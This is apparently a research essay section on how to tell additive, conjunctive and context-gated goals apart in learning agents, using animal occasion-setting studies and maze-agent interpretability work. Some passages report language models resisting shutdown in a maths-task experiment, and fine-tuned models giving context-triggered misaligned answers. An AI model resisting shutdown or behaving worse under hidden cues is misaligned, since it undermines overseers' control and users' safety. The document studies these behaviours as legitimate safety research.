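The effects of a second training stage seem at first to favour the Rescorla–Wagner theory. Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. If the values of elements add up, red and diamond are each worth 1/2 after the first stage, so a red cross is already worth 1/2. The second stage splits the missing 1/2 equally between red and cross, which leaves red at 3/4 and cross at 1/4. Without the first stage, cross would have been worth 1/2. The theory also predicts that order matters, because training on the red cross first would leave cross at 1/2 and diamond at 1/4. Brown and Young found such order effects when the two goals shared a feature.

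But Pearce's theory predicts the same directions. After training on the red diamond, a red cross is worth 1/4, so the second stage adds 3/4. A blue cross is then worth 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and a red ring is worth 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Each would be worth 1/4 if the agent had trained only on the red cross. The first stage therefore halves the value of crosses according to Rescorla and Wagner, and reduces it by a quarter according to Pearce. Only the sizes of the effects could distinguish the theories, but those sizes also depend on how easily the agent learns each feature.

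Features of the first goal also kept much of their value when the second goal lacked them. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Both theories predict this too, because the second stage does not change what the agent learned about blue or diamonds.

Experiments on people don't settle the matter either. In *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* (Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier, 2025), 174 students predicted how an imaginary creature would react to various foods. They learned that foods A and B each usually caused a certain reaction. One group then saw A and B together without the reaction, while another saw A alone without it. When A later appeared alone against a new background, the group that had seen the pair was much more likely to expect the reaction again. If people learned about elements,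 A should have lost strength during the trials with the pair, but if they learned about configurations, the pair should have lost strength while A kept most of its own. Pearce's theory fitted the students' answers best overall. Brudan and colleagues connected strength with choice using the same kind of choice rule as Brown and Young.

In *Affect-congruent attention modulates generalized reward expectations*, people's judgements of new combinations of familiar cues were closer to the average of the cues' values than to the sum. Pearce's theory also predicts this. *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* reports four experiments in which responses in the first few seconds after a stimulus fitted Pearce's theory, but later responses fitted theories that sum the elements. The same person can therefore look configural or elemental depending on when the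 experimenter measures the response.

Wagner and Rescorla themselves proposed a compromise to explain negative patterning, in which a compound produces an additional cue of its own that gains or loses strength like any other element. *SSCC TD* builds such cues into temporal-difference learning, a method also common in reinforcement learning. The additional cue plays the same role as b12, so for a maze agent the choice between elements and configurations depends largely on the size of b12.

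### Comparing the full match with the sum of its parts

The most direct way to estimate b12 is to let the agent choose between two objects of the same colour. Some mazes contain a red line and a red gem, and others contain a blue line and a blue gem. The value of the colour cancels out within each pair. The log-odds of choosing the line are therefore b2 + b12 for the red pair and b2 for the blue pair, and subtracting the second from the first gives b12.

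| Goal | b2 | b12 | Chooses the line, red pair | Chooses the line, blue pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Conjunctive | 1 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Exclusive | 1 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With 100 mazes for each pair, the standard error of the difference in log-odds for the conjunctive agent is about 0.44, so a bonus of 1.5 would be easy to detect. Another advantage of the design is that an agent that swaps the colours of two objects makes no error when both have the same colour.

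The exclusive agent reverses its preference between the two pairs, which is a crossover. The conjunctive result is less certain, because noisier choices between the unfamiliar blue objects could also make the preference for lines look weaker there.

The red line in this test should be identical to the one used in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld's result implies that a bonus may apply only to that exact object, so a red line of a different length or shade may give a smaller estimate of the bonus.

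### The compensation test

If a goal is additive, more of one feature can make up for the lack of the other. In the threshold example, an object with twice the usual amount of red and no line shape has a total of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, exactly the same as the red line from training. Under a strictly conjunctive goal, no amount of red is enough. With the values multiplied by 6 as before, the two agents behave as follows:

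| Test object | Redness | Line length | Additive goal | Strictly conjunctive goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary red gem | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Extra-red gem | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The agents are identical in the first two rows, the only kinds of object the designer would have checked in training. The difference in the third row matters in practice because the additive agent would abandon its task for any sufficiently red object.

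The experimenter has to plan this test before training, because if the training goal is already as red as the image format allows, nothing can be redder. The goal should therefore have a medium shade and length, which leaves room to increase either.

If the agent goes to the extra-red gem, it does not strictly require a line. It may still place extra value on the combination of red and line, in which case the gem needs more red to make up for the missing line. With b1, b2 and b12 all equal to 1, a gem would have to be three times as red as the training goal to have the same value, compared with twice as red when b12 is zero. These figures assume that value rises in proportion to redness, which an experimenter would have to check by varying the redness of lines.

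If the agent ignores the extra-red gem, it may have a strictly conjunctive goal, or it may not respond to redness beyond the level it saw in training. A control can distinguish these possibilities by offering two lines longer than the training goal, one medium red and one extra red. The added length is needed because an agent whose value depends on the scarcer of the two features would gain nothing from extra red on a line of ordinary length. If the agent prefers the redder long line but still ignores the extra-red gem, it responds to extra red only when the object is also a line.

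## A goal that changes with context

An agent that reaches only red objects on the right may have a goal that depends on context, rather than a goal of reaching that combination. Many human goals depend on context too. People use umbrellas when it rains, but they don't wish for rain so that they can use one.

A goal is context-dependent if one feature, the gate, decides whether the agent pursues the other, while the agent does not value the gate itself. If position is the gate, and red and right are coded as 1 and blue and left as 0, the value of an object is

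v = position × (b·colour),

which is b for a red object on the right and 0 for the other three. A strictly conjunctive goal gives the same four values.

The invented table of reach rates doesn't fit such a gate exactly. Moving a blue object from left to right raises the rate from 0.02 to 0.27, although a gate for red objects should make no difference to blue ones. The agent would also need something else, such as a weak attraction to the right-hand side.

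### What the table leaves open

Even a table that fits a gate perfectly does not show which feature is the gate. The formula fits equally well with colour and position swapped, and it then describes an agent that wants objects on the right but pursues them only if they are red. The swap also leaves the interaction contrast unchanged, because p10 and p01 have the same sign in it. A crossover is just as ambiguous. If an agent goes to red objects on the right and blue objects on the left, the colour it wants may depend on the side, or the side it wants may depend on the colour.

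The table also can't show whether the agent has a gated goal or a single value function over object and context together. Suppose the agent uses one set of values, v_right, when the object is on the right and another, v_left, when it is on the left. An analyst can always define a single function V(object, context) that equals v_right in the first case and v_left in the second, and this function predicts the same choices in every maze.

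There is still a difference in how the agent compares one context with another. Under the logistic choice rule, a choice between A and B in context c depends only on V(A, c) − V(B, c). If we add a number k(c) to the value of every outcome in that context, including reaching the distractor and running out of time, k(c) cancels. So as long as the experimenter sets the context, the agent's choices contain no information about k.

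| Outcome | Values the combination | Has a gated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Object on the right, agent reaches red | 1 | 1 |
| Object on the right, agent reaches nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Object on the left, agent reaches red | 0 | 1 |
| Object on the left, agent reaches nothing | 0 | 1 |

The last column differs from the middle one only in the 1 added to both outcomes on the left. Both agents pursue a red object on the right and are indifferent to it on the left. The agent in the middle column has a reason to get an object on the left moved to the right, because its best outcome is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The best outcome for the agent in the last column is 1 on either side.

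So the distinction matters for prediction when the agent can influence the context. It can also matter when the experimenter introduces a new object, since a gate that controls one goal may control others, or when the context cue disappears before the object appears.

### Occasion setting in animals

Psychologists have studied gates of this kind since the 1980s as occasion setting. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone, and food follows only if a light came on beforehand. *Occasion Setting* (Fraser and Holland, 2019) reviews the evidence on what the rat learns. It might learn that the light predicts food, or that the tone predicts food only after the light. In the second case, the light is called an occasion setter.

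Robert Ross and Peter Holland separated these possibilities in 1981. Rats respond to certain lights paired with food by rearing up and then standing quietly with their heads in the food cup, but certain sounds make them startle and jerk their heads. When a light and a tone came on together, the rats reared, so the light controlled the response. When the light came first, the rats also jerked their heads during the tone, which they did only if the light had preceded it. The tone therefore controlled the head-jerking, and the light determined whether it occurred.

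Another test is to present the light many times without food. This weakens the rearing, but in most experiments where the light had come before the tone in training, the rats still responded to the tone when the light preceded it. A gate can therefore keep its effect after losing its own link to reward. A stimulus can even predict food when it appears alone and also signal that another stimulus will bring none.

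According to Fraser and Holland, occasion setting is most likely when the two stimuli are far apart in time and different in kind, such as a light and a sound. Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings (2012), in *US specificity of occasion setting*, point out that if both stimuli came at the same time and had the same relation to the reward, an animal could not identify one as the gate. A maze in which the goal object is always red and always on the right is close to that situation, because the agent sees both features together. If agents are like rats in this respect, a gate is more plausible when one feature belongs to the surroundings, such as the colour of the walls. Many researchers have found that the place where an animal is trained often acts like an occasion setter.

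### The transfer test

Researchers identify a gate mainly by pairing the signal with a separately trained stimulus and testing whether the signal's control transfers to it. If the light simply predicts food, it should increase responding to any stimulus that follows it. In hierarchical theories, the light acts on the link between the tone and the food, so it should affect only links of a suitable kind. Configural theories treat the light and the tone as one pattern, so they predict more transfer the more the new pair resembles the old one.

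Fraser and Holland report that, fairly consistently across species and methods, an occasion setter has little or no effect on a stimulus that was trained alone, but a larger, usually incomplete effect on the target of another occasion setter. It is less clear how much transfer to expect, since Bonardi has consistently found less than Holland.

Bonardi and colleagues ran an experiment for which hierarchical and standard configural theories predict different results. They trained 16 rats with two lights and two sounds. One sound was followed by sucrose if the first light preceded it, and the other was followed by oil if the second light preceded it. None of the four stimuli was followed by either outcome when presented alone. Two more sounds were followed by an outcome without a light before them, one by sucrose and the other by oil. In the test, each light preceded each of these two additional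 sounds. A hierarchical theory predicts more responding when the light and the sound had the same outcome in training. Standard configural theory predicts no difference, because the outcome is not part of the pattern.

In the first two tests, the rats responded at practically the same rate whether or not the outcomes matched. At the start, for example, they made 10.65 responses per minute when the outcomes matched and 10.28 when they did not. In the third test, which contained more of the critical trials, they responded more when the outcomes matched (p = 0.023). A second experiment with the stimuli exchanged produced the same effect (p = 0.034). Responding was 1.25 times as high for matching outcomes as for non-matching ones in the first half of that test and 1.67 times as high in the second half.

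The researchers also replaced the signal instead of the target, using lights that had themselves been followed by sucrose or oil. The ratios were 1.05 and 1.01. This asymmetry suggests that signal and target play different roles, which is hard to explain if they are equal parts of one pattern. A last experiment combined stimuli that had never been occasion setters. Responding was either no different or greater when the outcomes differed, so adding up the predictions of food cannot explain the advantage of matching outcomes. However, the groups were small, the p-values were modest, and the effect did not appear in two of the first experiment's three tests.

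*Ambiguity drives higher-order Pavlovian learning* (Zbozinek, Perez and colleagues, 2022) reports two preregistered online experiments, in which 58 and 67 people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they expected a 12-cent bonus. In one experiment, a shape brought the bonus only if a sound came before it. A picture of a landscape shown before the sound cancelled the sound's effect, so the shape brought no bonus.

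The critical test put this picture before a different sound and shape that together had always brought the bonus. The picture had a limited effect, with ratings staying closer to those for the reliable pair than to those for the cancelled one (p = 0.005). The researchers then taught participants that a second picture cancelled the bonus for this pair. After that, the first picture lowered expectations much more than before (p < 0.001), although participants had never seen it cancel the bonus for that pair. The stimuli were the same in both tests, so their physical resemblance to the trained ones can't explain the change. An experiment in which the picture restored the bonus instead of cancelling it gave the corresponding result.

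Some predictions failed. In the mirror-image experiment, a signal that cancelled the bonus for one image should have had little effect on an image that had always brought a bonus, but in two of three tests the ratings were about halfway between the alternatives. Zbozinek and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar combinations may make people uncertain. People can also reason that "landscapes cancel bonuses", which would produce transfer without the learning mechanism that the researchers propose. In a commentary on *Are You Studying Occasion Setting?* by Leising, Nerz and colleagues, Lee reports that most people in her experiments learned something like an occasion setter, but that individuals differed substantially.

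### Moving the context cue in a maze

Suppose an agent learned in mazes where reaching a line gives a reward only if the walls are red. If the walls are white, the line gives nothing. To run a transfer test, the experimenter also needs a second object with a gate of its own, such as a gem that gives a reward only if the walls are green. The new combination is then the gem with red walls:

| Test maze | Red walls open a general gate | Agent values each trained combination |
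|---|---|---|
| Line, red walls | Approaches | Approaches |
| Gem, green walls | Approaches | Approaches |
| Gem, red walls | Approaches, perhaps less often | Ignores |
| Gem, blue walls | Ignores | Ignores |
| Gem, white walls | Ignores | Ignores |

The blue walls are a control, because the agent might approach a gem whenever the walls are not white. A third object that gives a reward whatever the wall colour would be another useful control. If red walls also make the agent approach that object more often, they probably make the agent more ready to approach anything.

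A positive result is more informative than a negative one. Bonardi's experiments suggest that a gate can be specific to its own object, so an agent that ignores the gem may still have a gated goal. But a positive result could also occur because the network represents red and green walls similarly, so the comparison with blue walls matters.

The experimenter can also remove the cue partway through, making the walls red for the first few steps and white before the line comes into view. If the agent then goes to the line, the red walls have switched on a goal that outlasts them. A light had a similar effect on Bonardi's rats, even though it ended five seconds before the sound. The line should not be visible earlier, or the agent may just continue in the direction it had already chosen. If the agent ignores the line, the experimenter can conclude little, because a network without memory responds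 only to the current image, and an agent with memory may have learned to drop the goal when the walls turn white.

If an agent was trained on red lines, the experimenter can test whether the line itself has to be red by making the line grey and the floor red. If redness is a gate, red anywhere in the scene may be enough for the agent to pursue the grey line, whereas an agent that values red lines should ignore it. But an agent that values red lines might still pursue the grey one if a binding failure makes it attribute the floor's red to the line. To distinguish a binding failure from a gate, the experimenter can confine the red to a patch and vary its distance from the line. Binding failures should become rarer with distance, while a gate that responds to the whole scene should work equally well wherever the patch is. The grey line must also be as visible against the floor as the red one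 was.

### Paying to change the context

An agent that values a line and red walls together should be willing to accept a penalty to make the walls red. Suppose the maze has white walls, and a switch turns them red. Reaching the line while the walls are red is worth 1 to the agent, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1, as in Brown and Young's training. The agent can use the switch and then walk to the line, or it can leave at once through an exit beside the start, which has no penalty and is worth 0.

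With seven steps to the switch and the line, the total cost is 0.7. The agent that values the combination gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 by using the switch. An agent with a gated goal doesn't want the line while the walls are white. If it judges the plan by what it wants now, the plan is worth 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, so it should leave. Multiplying these values by 5 and applying the logistic choice rule gives the share of mazes in which each agent uses the switch:

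| Steps | Cost | Values the combination | Has a gated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The experimenter can also vary the cost to measure how much the agent values the combination, since an agent that values it at 1 should use the switch half the time when the cost is 1. The gated agent mistakenly uses a low-cost switch in 18% of mazes, so the experimenter needs to compare the switch with a dummy that does nothing. The gated agent should use both equally often.

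A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a similar prediction in a more general setting. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains it with an agent that people can turn off by pressing a button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent plans ahead and cares only about outcomes, not about having tampered with the button. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to press it if it has the opposite preference.

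Thorstad objects that a preference can be conditional. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent with a conditional preference may still interfere with the condition, depending on how it evaluates the future. Suppose an agent's goal is gated so that it pursues the line when the walls are red. If it judges the future by that goal while the walls are red, it has a reason to stop them from turning white.

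An agent can also have no reason to influence its context. *Human Control* (2023) describes a design called causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if its own actions could not affect the chance of receiving one. In the maze, such an agent would assume a fixed probability q that the walls will be red when it reaches the line. Leaving the switch alone is then worth q × 1, and using it is worth q × 1 minus the penalty for using it, so using the switch is always worse.

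| Agent | Pays to turn white walls red | Pays to stop red walls turning white |
|---|---|---|
| Values the combination | Yes | Yes |
| Gated goal, judges the future by its present goal | No | Yes |
| Gated goal, ignores its own influence on the walls | No | No |

The test should therefore start with the gate closed, when the walls are not red. If the walls start out red, an agent with a gated goal may accept a loss to keep them red and so appear to value the combination.

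Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that resembles a test with the gate open. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. For most of these models, then, the resistance seems to have depended more on unclear instructions than on a firm preference for continuing.

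An agent may also give something up for the switch because the gate has acquired value of its own. In *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value*, Fraser and Janak trained rats with a light that signalled when a sound would bring food, then let them work for brief presentations of each stimulus without food. The rats worked more for the light than for the sound, even after four sessions in which the light appeared alone and no food came. The light may thus have been both a gate and attractive in itself, and a maze agent might similarly come to value red walls. The experimenter should therefore also offer the switch in mazes without a line, where an agent that gives something up for it values the red walls themselves.

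In this test, an agent that can't plan won't use the switch to turn the walls red, whatever its goal. Many maze agents only react to the current image, and an agent that has never met the switch can't know what it does. But if the experimenter trains the agent to use the switch and then rewards it for reaching the line, the training may create the behaviour the test is meant to detect. It's better to teach the switch in a separate task, such as one where it opens a door to an object the agent always pursues. The agent's failure to turn the walls red is evidence of a gated goal only if it uses the switch in the separate task, where it has to give up as much to do so.

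### Context and behaviour in language models

None of the maze experiments described so far let an agent change its context. The best recent evidence that training can make behaviour depend on context comes from language models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models after further training on harmful examples. Such training can produce emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to the examples.

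One of their experiments is a 2×2 design. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and seven on secure code. They then asked every copy general questions, such as ones about gender roles, either plainly or inside a text about preparing materials for a class. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came inside the classroom text. The rate was near zero in the other three cells.

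This looks like a gate, but additive effects in log-odds could produce much the same pattern. If the training and the classroom text each added 3.2 to the log-odds, the rates could be 0.01%, 0.3%, 0.3% and 7.1%. The effect also depended on the model. In the same experiment with GPT-4o, the classroom text produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

A larger effect appeared when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and varied the proportions. They asked the questions either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

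| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The format clearly has a large effect on these models' answers, but it is unclear whether it is a gate in this section's sense. One factor in the design is the training data, which is not a feature of the situation the model faces. The models also only answered questions and could not bring about or avoid the code format, so the experiment can't show whether they value it.

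Another of their experiments comes closer to a transfer test. The researchers trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless, then gave them pairs of prompts unrelated to recipes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, and never to the same sentence about a road trip. The influence of fish carried over from recipes to general advice. But a configural theory can explain this too, since a prompt about fishing resembles a fish recipe more than a prompt about driving does. The researchers would have needed a second topic with its own gate, like the gem with green walls, to separate the theories.

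A model can also respond to a different cue from the one the experimenter had in mind. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, the nine copies they analysed almost never gave their name as Hitler, and with the training instruction they nearly always did. They also did so at substantial rates when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". An experimenter who assumed that the copies were responding to the instruction's meaning would have predicted the opposite, so the wording and meaning of a context cue are worth varying separately.

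## Two drives that compete for control

An agent can follow colour on one side of a maze and ignore it on the other although its goals never change. It may have competing drives, such as one towards red objects and one towards the right-hand side of the maze, whatever is there. Suppose an experimenter crosses colour with position and counts how often such an agent reaches the test object:

| | Right | Left |
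|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Blue | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Colour adds 0.45 to the rate on the left and nothing on the right. Converting the rates to log-odds does not remove this interaction, because colour then adds 2.94 on the left and still nothing on the right, which gives an interaction contrast of −2.94.

The interaction arises because the outcome measure is whether the agent reaches the object, and either drive can bring it there. When the object is on the right, the drive towards that side is enough, and the agent fails only in the 2% of mazes where it gets stuck. When a red object is on the left, the drives pull in opposite directions, and the agent follows each about half the time. When a blue object is on the left, the drive to the right acts alone, and the agent reaches the object only by accident.

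The table also fits a context-dependent goal, in which the agent wants red objects only when they are on the left. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter can move the right-hand object into a side passage, off the route to the right-hand end, so that the drive to the right takes the agent past the object. If each drive still wins half the time, the rates on the right become 0.50 for red and 0.05 for blue, the same as on the left, and the interaction disappears. If the agent instead wants red objects only on the left, colour will still have no effect on the right.

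### When the drives add up

Competing drives don't always produce an interaction in log-odds. Suppose the agent makes a single choice at a junction, with the object on one side and nothing on the other, and each drive adds 3 to the log-odds of the turn it favours. The log-odds of turning towards the object are then

- red on the right: 3 + 3 = 6, a rate of 0.998
- blue on the right: 3, a rate of 0.95
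- red on the left: 3 − 3 = 0, a rate of 0.50
- blue on the left: −3, a rate of 0.05.

The contrast is 6 − 0 − 3 + (−3) = 0. These rates are very close to those in the first table. The only clear difference between the two agents is how much colour matters on the right. With 100 mazes per cell, the difference between 0.998 and 0.95 is only about two standard errors, so the experimenter would need many more mazes on the right.

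This agent also behaves exactly like one with an additive goal that values an object for being red and for being on the right. The experimenter can tell the two apart by removing the object. An agent with a drive towards the right-hand side will still go there, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right without the coin, while an agent that values only objects has no reason to go.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

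The most detailed study of an agent drawn to two things concerns a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained several versions. In one, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. In others, the cheese was placed at random within a larger region around the corner. Agents still went to the corner in tests, even though the cheese had not always been there during training, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

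*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the network for which this region was 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives the whole maze as a 64×64 image. In training, it learned to find the cheese nearly every time. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, it sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and occasionally to neither.

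The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The decision square is where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Mini and colleagues ran the agent through 10,000 mazes. They discarded mazes where the cheese is on the way to the corner, which have no decision square, and mazes where the cheese is inside the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese is correct 71.4% of the time.

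They then used logistic regression to predict the outcome from features of the maze. Three distances gave an accuracy of 82.4% on mazes that the regression had not seen, which eliminates more than a third of the baseline's errors. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, if the path from the decision square to the cheese was short, and if the straight line between them was short. Leaving out one distance at a time gives an idea of how much each contributes:

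| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without path to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

Path length and straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886, so either can largely replace the other. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, reported in a companion post that accuracy falls to 77.3% when both are removed.

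Evidence beyond the regression supports the effect of path length. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping all the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first step, which rules out the trivial explanation that a longer path gives an agent with random actions more chances to go wrong.

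The separate effect of straight-line distance is much less certain. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer found that dropping this distance from the regression did not reduce its accuracy. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for 13 networks with different training regions. In all 13, a longer path to the cheese and a greater distance between the cheese and the corner each predicted a lower chance of reaching the cheese. A longer straight-line distance did so in nine networks, had no effect in three, and had the opposite effect in one.

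### Edits inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. By inspection, they found eleven channels whose activity followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

One experiment tested whether the mouse's choices depend on these channels by replacing their activity with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should change the choice only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's location,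 though the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any of these edits, so channels other than these eleven must also guide the mouse to it.

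The researchers could also influence the mouse's attraction to the cheese and its attraction to the top right corner separately. They subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector during a run, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They computed a second vector from a maze they had edited so that its reachable top right square was higher up. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. In an example maze, using both edits at once produced both effects.

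The researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner, but the reverse edits failed. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it seek the corner less.

Later work on the same network suggests that the two attractions share parts. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) reports that, in mazes like those in training, high activity in one channel of the last convolutional layer indicated that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the large mazes where the channel was highly active, but it usually did not find the cheese. Changing the channel raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner.

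The proposed explanation is that many components each make an action more likely, sometimes one towards the cheese and sometimes one towards the corner, and the last layers add up these effects. The mouse could then be attracted to both the cheese and the corner without having a separate mechanism for each.

### Whether the mouse's goals depend on context

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has "multiple, context-dependent goals". They argue that features of the maze predict whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, so the choice is not random. But two fixed drives whose pull weakens with distance would also make the choice predictable.

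Suppose the corner has a constant pull of 2, and the cheese has a pull of 4 minus 0.3 for each step of the path to it. When the cheese is four steps away, the log-odds of choosing it are 4 − 1.2 − 2 = 0.8, so the mouse chooses it 69% of the time. When the cheese is twelve steps away, the log-odds are 4 − 3.6 − 2 = −1.6, so the mouse chooses it 17% of the time. The mouse usually goes to the cheese in the first maze and to the corner in the second, although its two drives are the same in each.

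The regression has this form. It adds the effects of the three distances and has no interaction terms, so it could not have detected a gate. If closeness to the corner switched on the goal of getting cheese, path length would matter when the cheese was near the corner and hardly at all when it was far away. One could test for this by adding the product of these two distances to the regression and checking whether it improves predictions for new mazes, though an interaction could still come from the way the outcome is measured. Grietzer's impression that closeness has a fairly smooth effect, without thresholds, is some evidence against a sharp gate.

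Two fixed drives could explain why the distance from the cheese to the corner is the strongest predictor, although the fit isn't obvious. A mouse that simply wants cheese should want it equally everywhere. In a post with the same title as the later paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe a maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further away. But if the corner drive pushes up and right, it also pushes towards cheese that lies up and to the right. The two drives would then agree more often when the cheese is near the corner, without either one changing.

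Grietzer's post argues against a simple utility function, in which the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value and the agent discounts both by the time it takes to reach them. That time depends only on the path, so such an agent should ignore straight-line distance. The post suggests that the network may be better described in terms of "shards", which are parts of the network that each favour certain actions and gain influence in situations similar to those where training rewarded them. But the argument relies on the effect that disappeared in the second batch of runs.

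The post also concedes that a different utility function might explain the two well-supported effects. This agent

- receives value on every turn, and more of it the closer it is to the top right corner,
- receives a fixed value for reaching the cheese,
- does not know that reaching the cheese ends the run, and
- discounts the future.

Such an agent gives up little by going to cheese near the corner, because it stays close to the corner throughout. A long trip to cheese in the opposite corner means many turns with little value. Path length and the distance from cheese to corner would therefore both affect the agent's choices, even though its utility function never changes. The researchers doubted that this model would predict the behaviour well, but they did not fit it.

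One reader of the posts asked why the channel that follows the cheese should count as part of a motivation, when it may only represent where the cheese is. The researchers replied that any motivation consists of parts that are not motivations themselves, and that different channels seem to start slightly different cheese-seeking computations. This answer is reasonable, but it means that we cannot tell from the edits alone whether they changed what the mouse wants or what it perceives.

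Another reader warned that correlated distances make regression coefficients unreliable, including their signs. The first version of the analysis included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner, and the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was further away. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite, but a third reader pointed out that the mouse should behave this way if effort makes both destinations less attractive. The sign of this coefficient supports fixed drives only weakly, because Grietzer later found that it changed depending on which other variables were in the regression and dismissed it as an artefact.

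Another objection was that the pattern might result from narrow training, and that slightly different training might produce a mouse whose only goal is cheese. The researchers replied that even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner, though it rarely missed the cheese.

### Placing the attractions in different directions

A conflict test puts the cheese and the corner on opposite sides of a junction, so that every step towards one is a step away from the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in their own cheese mazes, the mouse may be able to reach the corner only by passing through the cheese. A conflict test should avoid this layout, because a mouse that wants only the corner would get the cheese as well.

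The experimenter can vary the length of both paths and read the probability of each turn from the network. Suppose the pull of the cheese is again 4 minus 0.3 per step, and the pull of the corner is now 3 minus 0.3 per step. Compare this with an agent that behaves the same way near the corner but ignores the cheese when the corner is far away:

| Steps to cheese | Steps to corner | Turns to cheese, fixed drives | Turns to cheese, gated goal |
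|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Moving the corner further away makes the agent with fixed drives more likely to choose the cheese and the agent with the gated goal less likely. For the agent with fixed drives, the two features do not interact in log-odds, because the path to the cheese changes the log-odds by 2.4 at either distance from the corner.

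Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a network of the same kind on several conflicts between the cheese and the corner. With the cheese in the bottom left and the mouse elsewhere, the mouse moved right, towards the corner, with a probability of 69%. It also headed for the corner when the cheese and the corner were equally far away. They considered whether the mouse was going to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese, but when they placed it in the corner with the cheese far off, it moved left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. These results suggest that the corner strongly attracts the mouse, but each comes from a single maze.

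*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) maps the mouse's most likely direction of movement at every square of a 15×15 maze without internal walls, which shows how the cheese's influence varies with distance. It reports that the cheese changed the mouse's direction only when the mouse was close to it, and that its effect on the network's later layers had largely faded about four squares away along the diagonal. Yet a simple decoder could detect whether there was cheese from the activity of most layers, wherever the mouse was. The network therefore contains information about distant cheese that doesn't change the mouse's direction. This fits a gate that opens at close range, but it also fits a pull that weakens steeply with distance.

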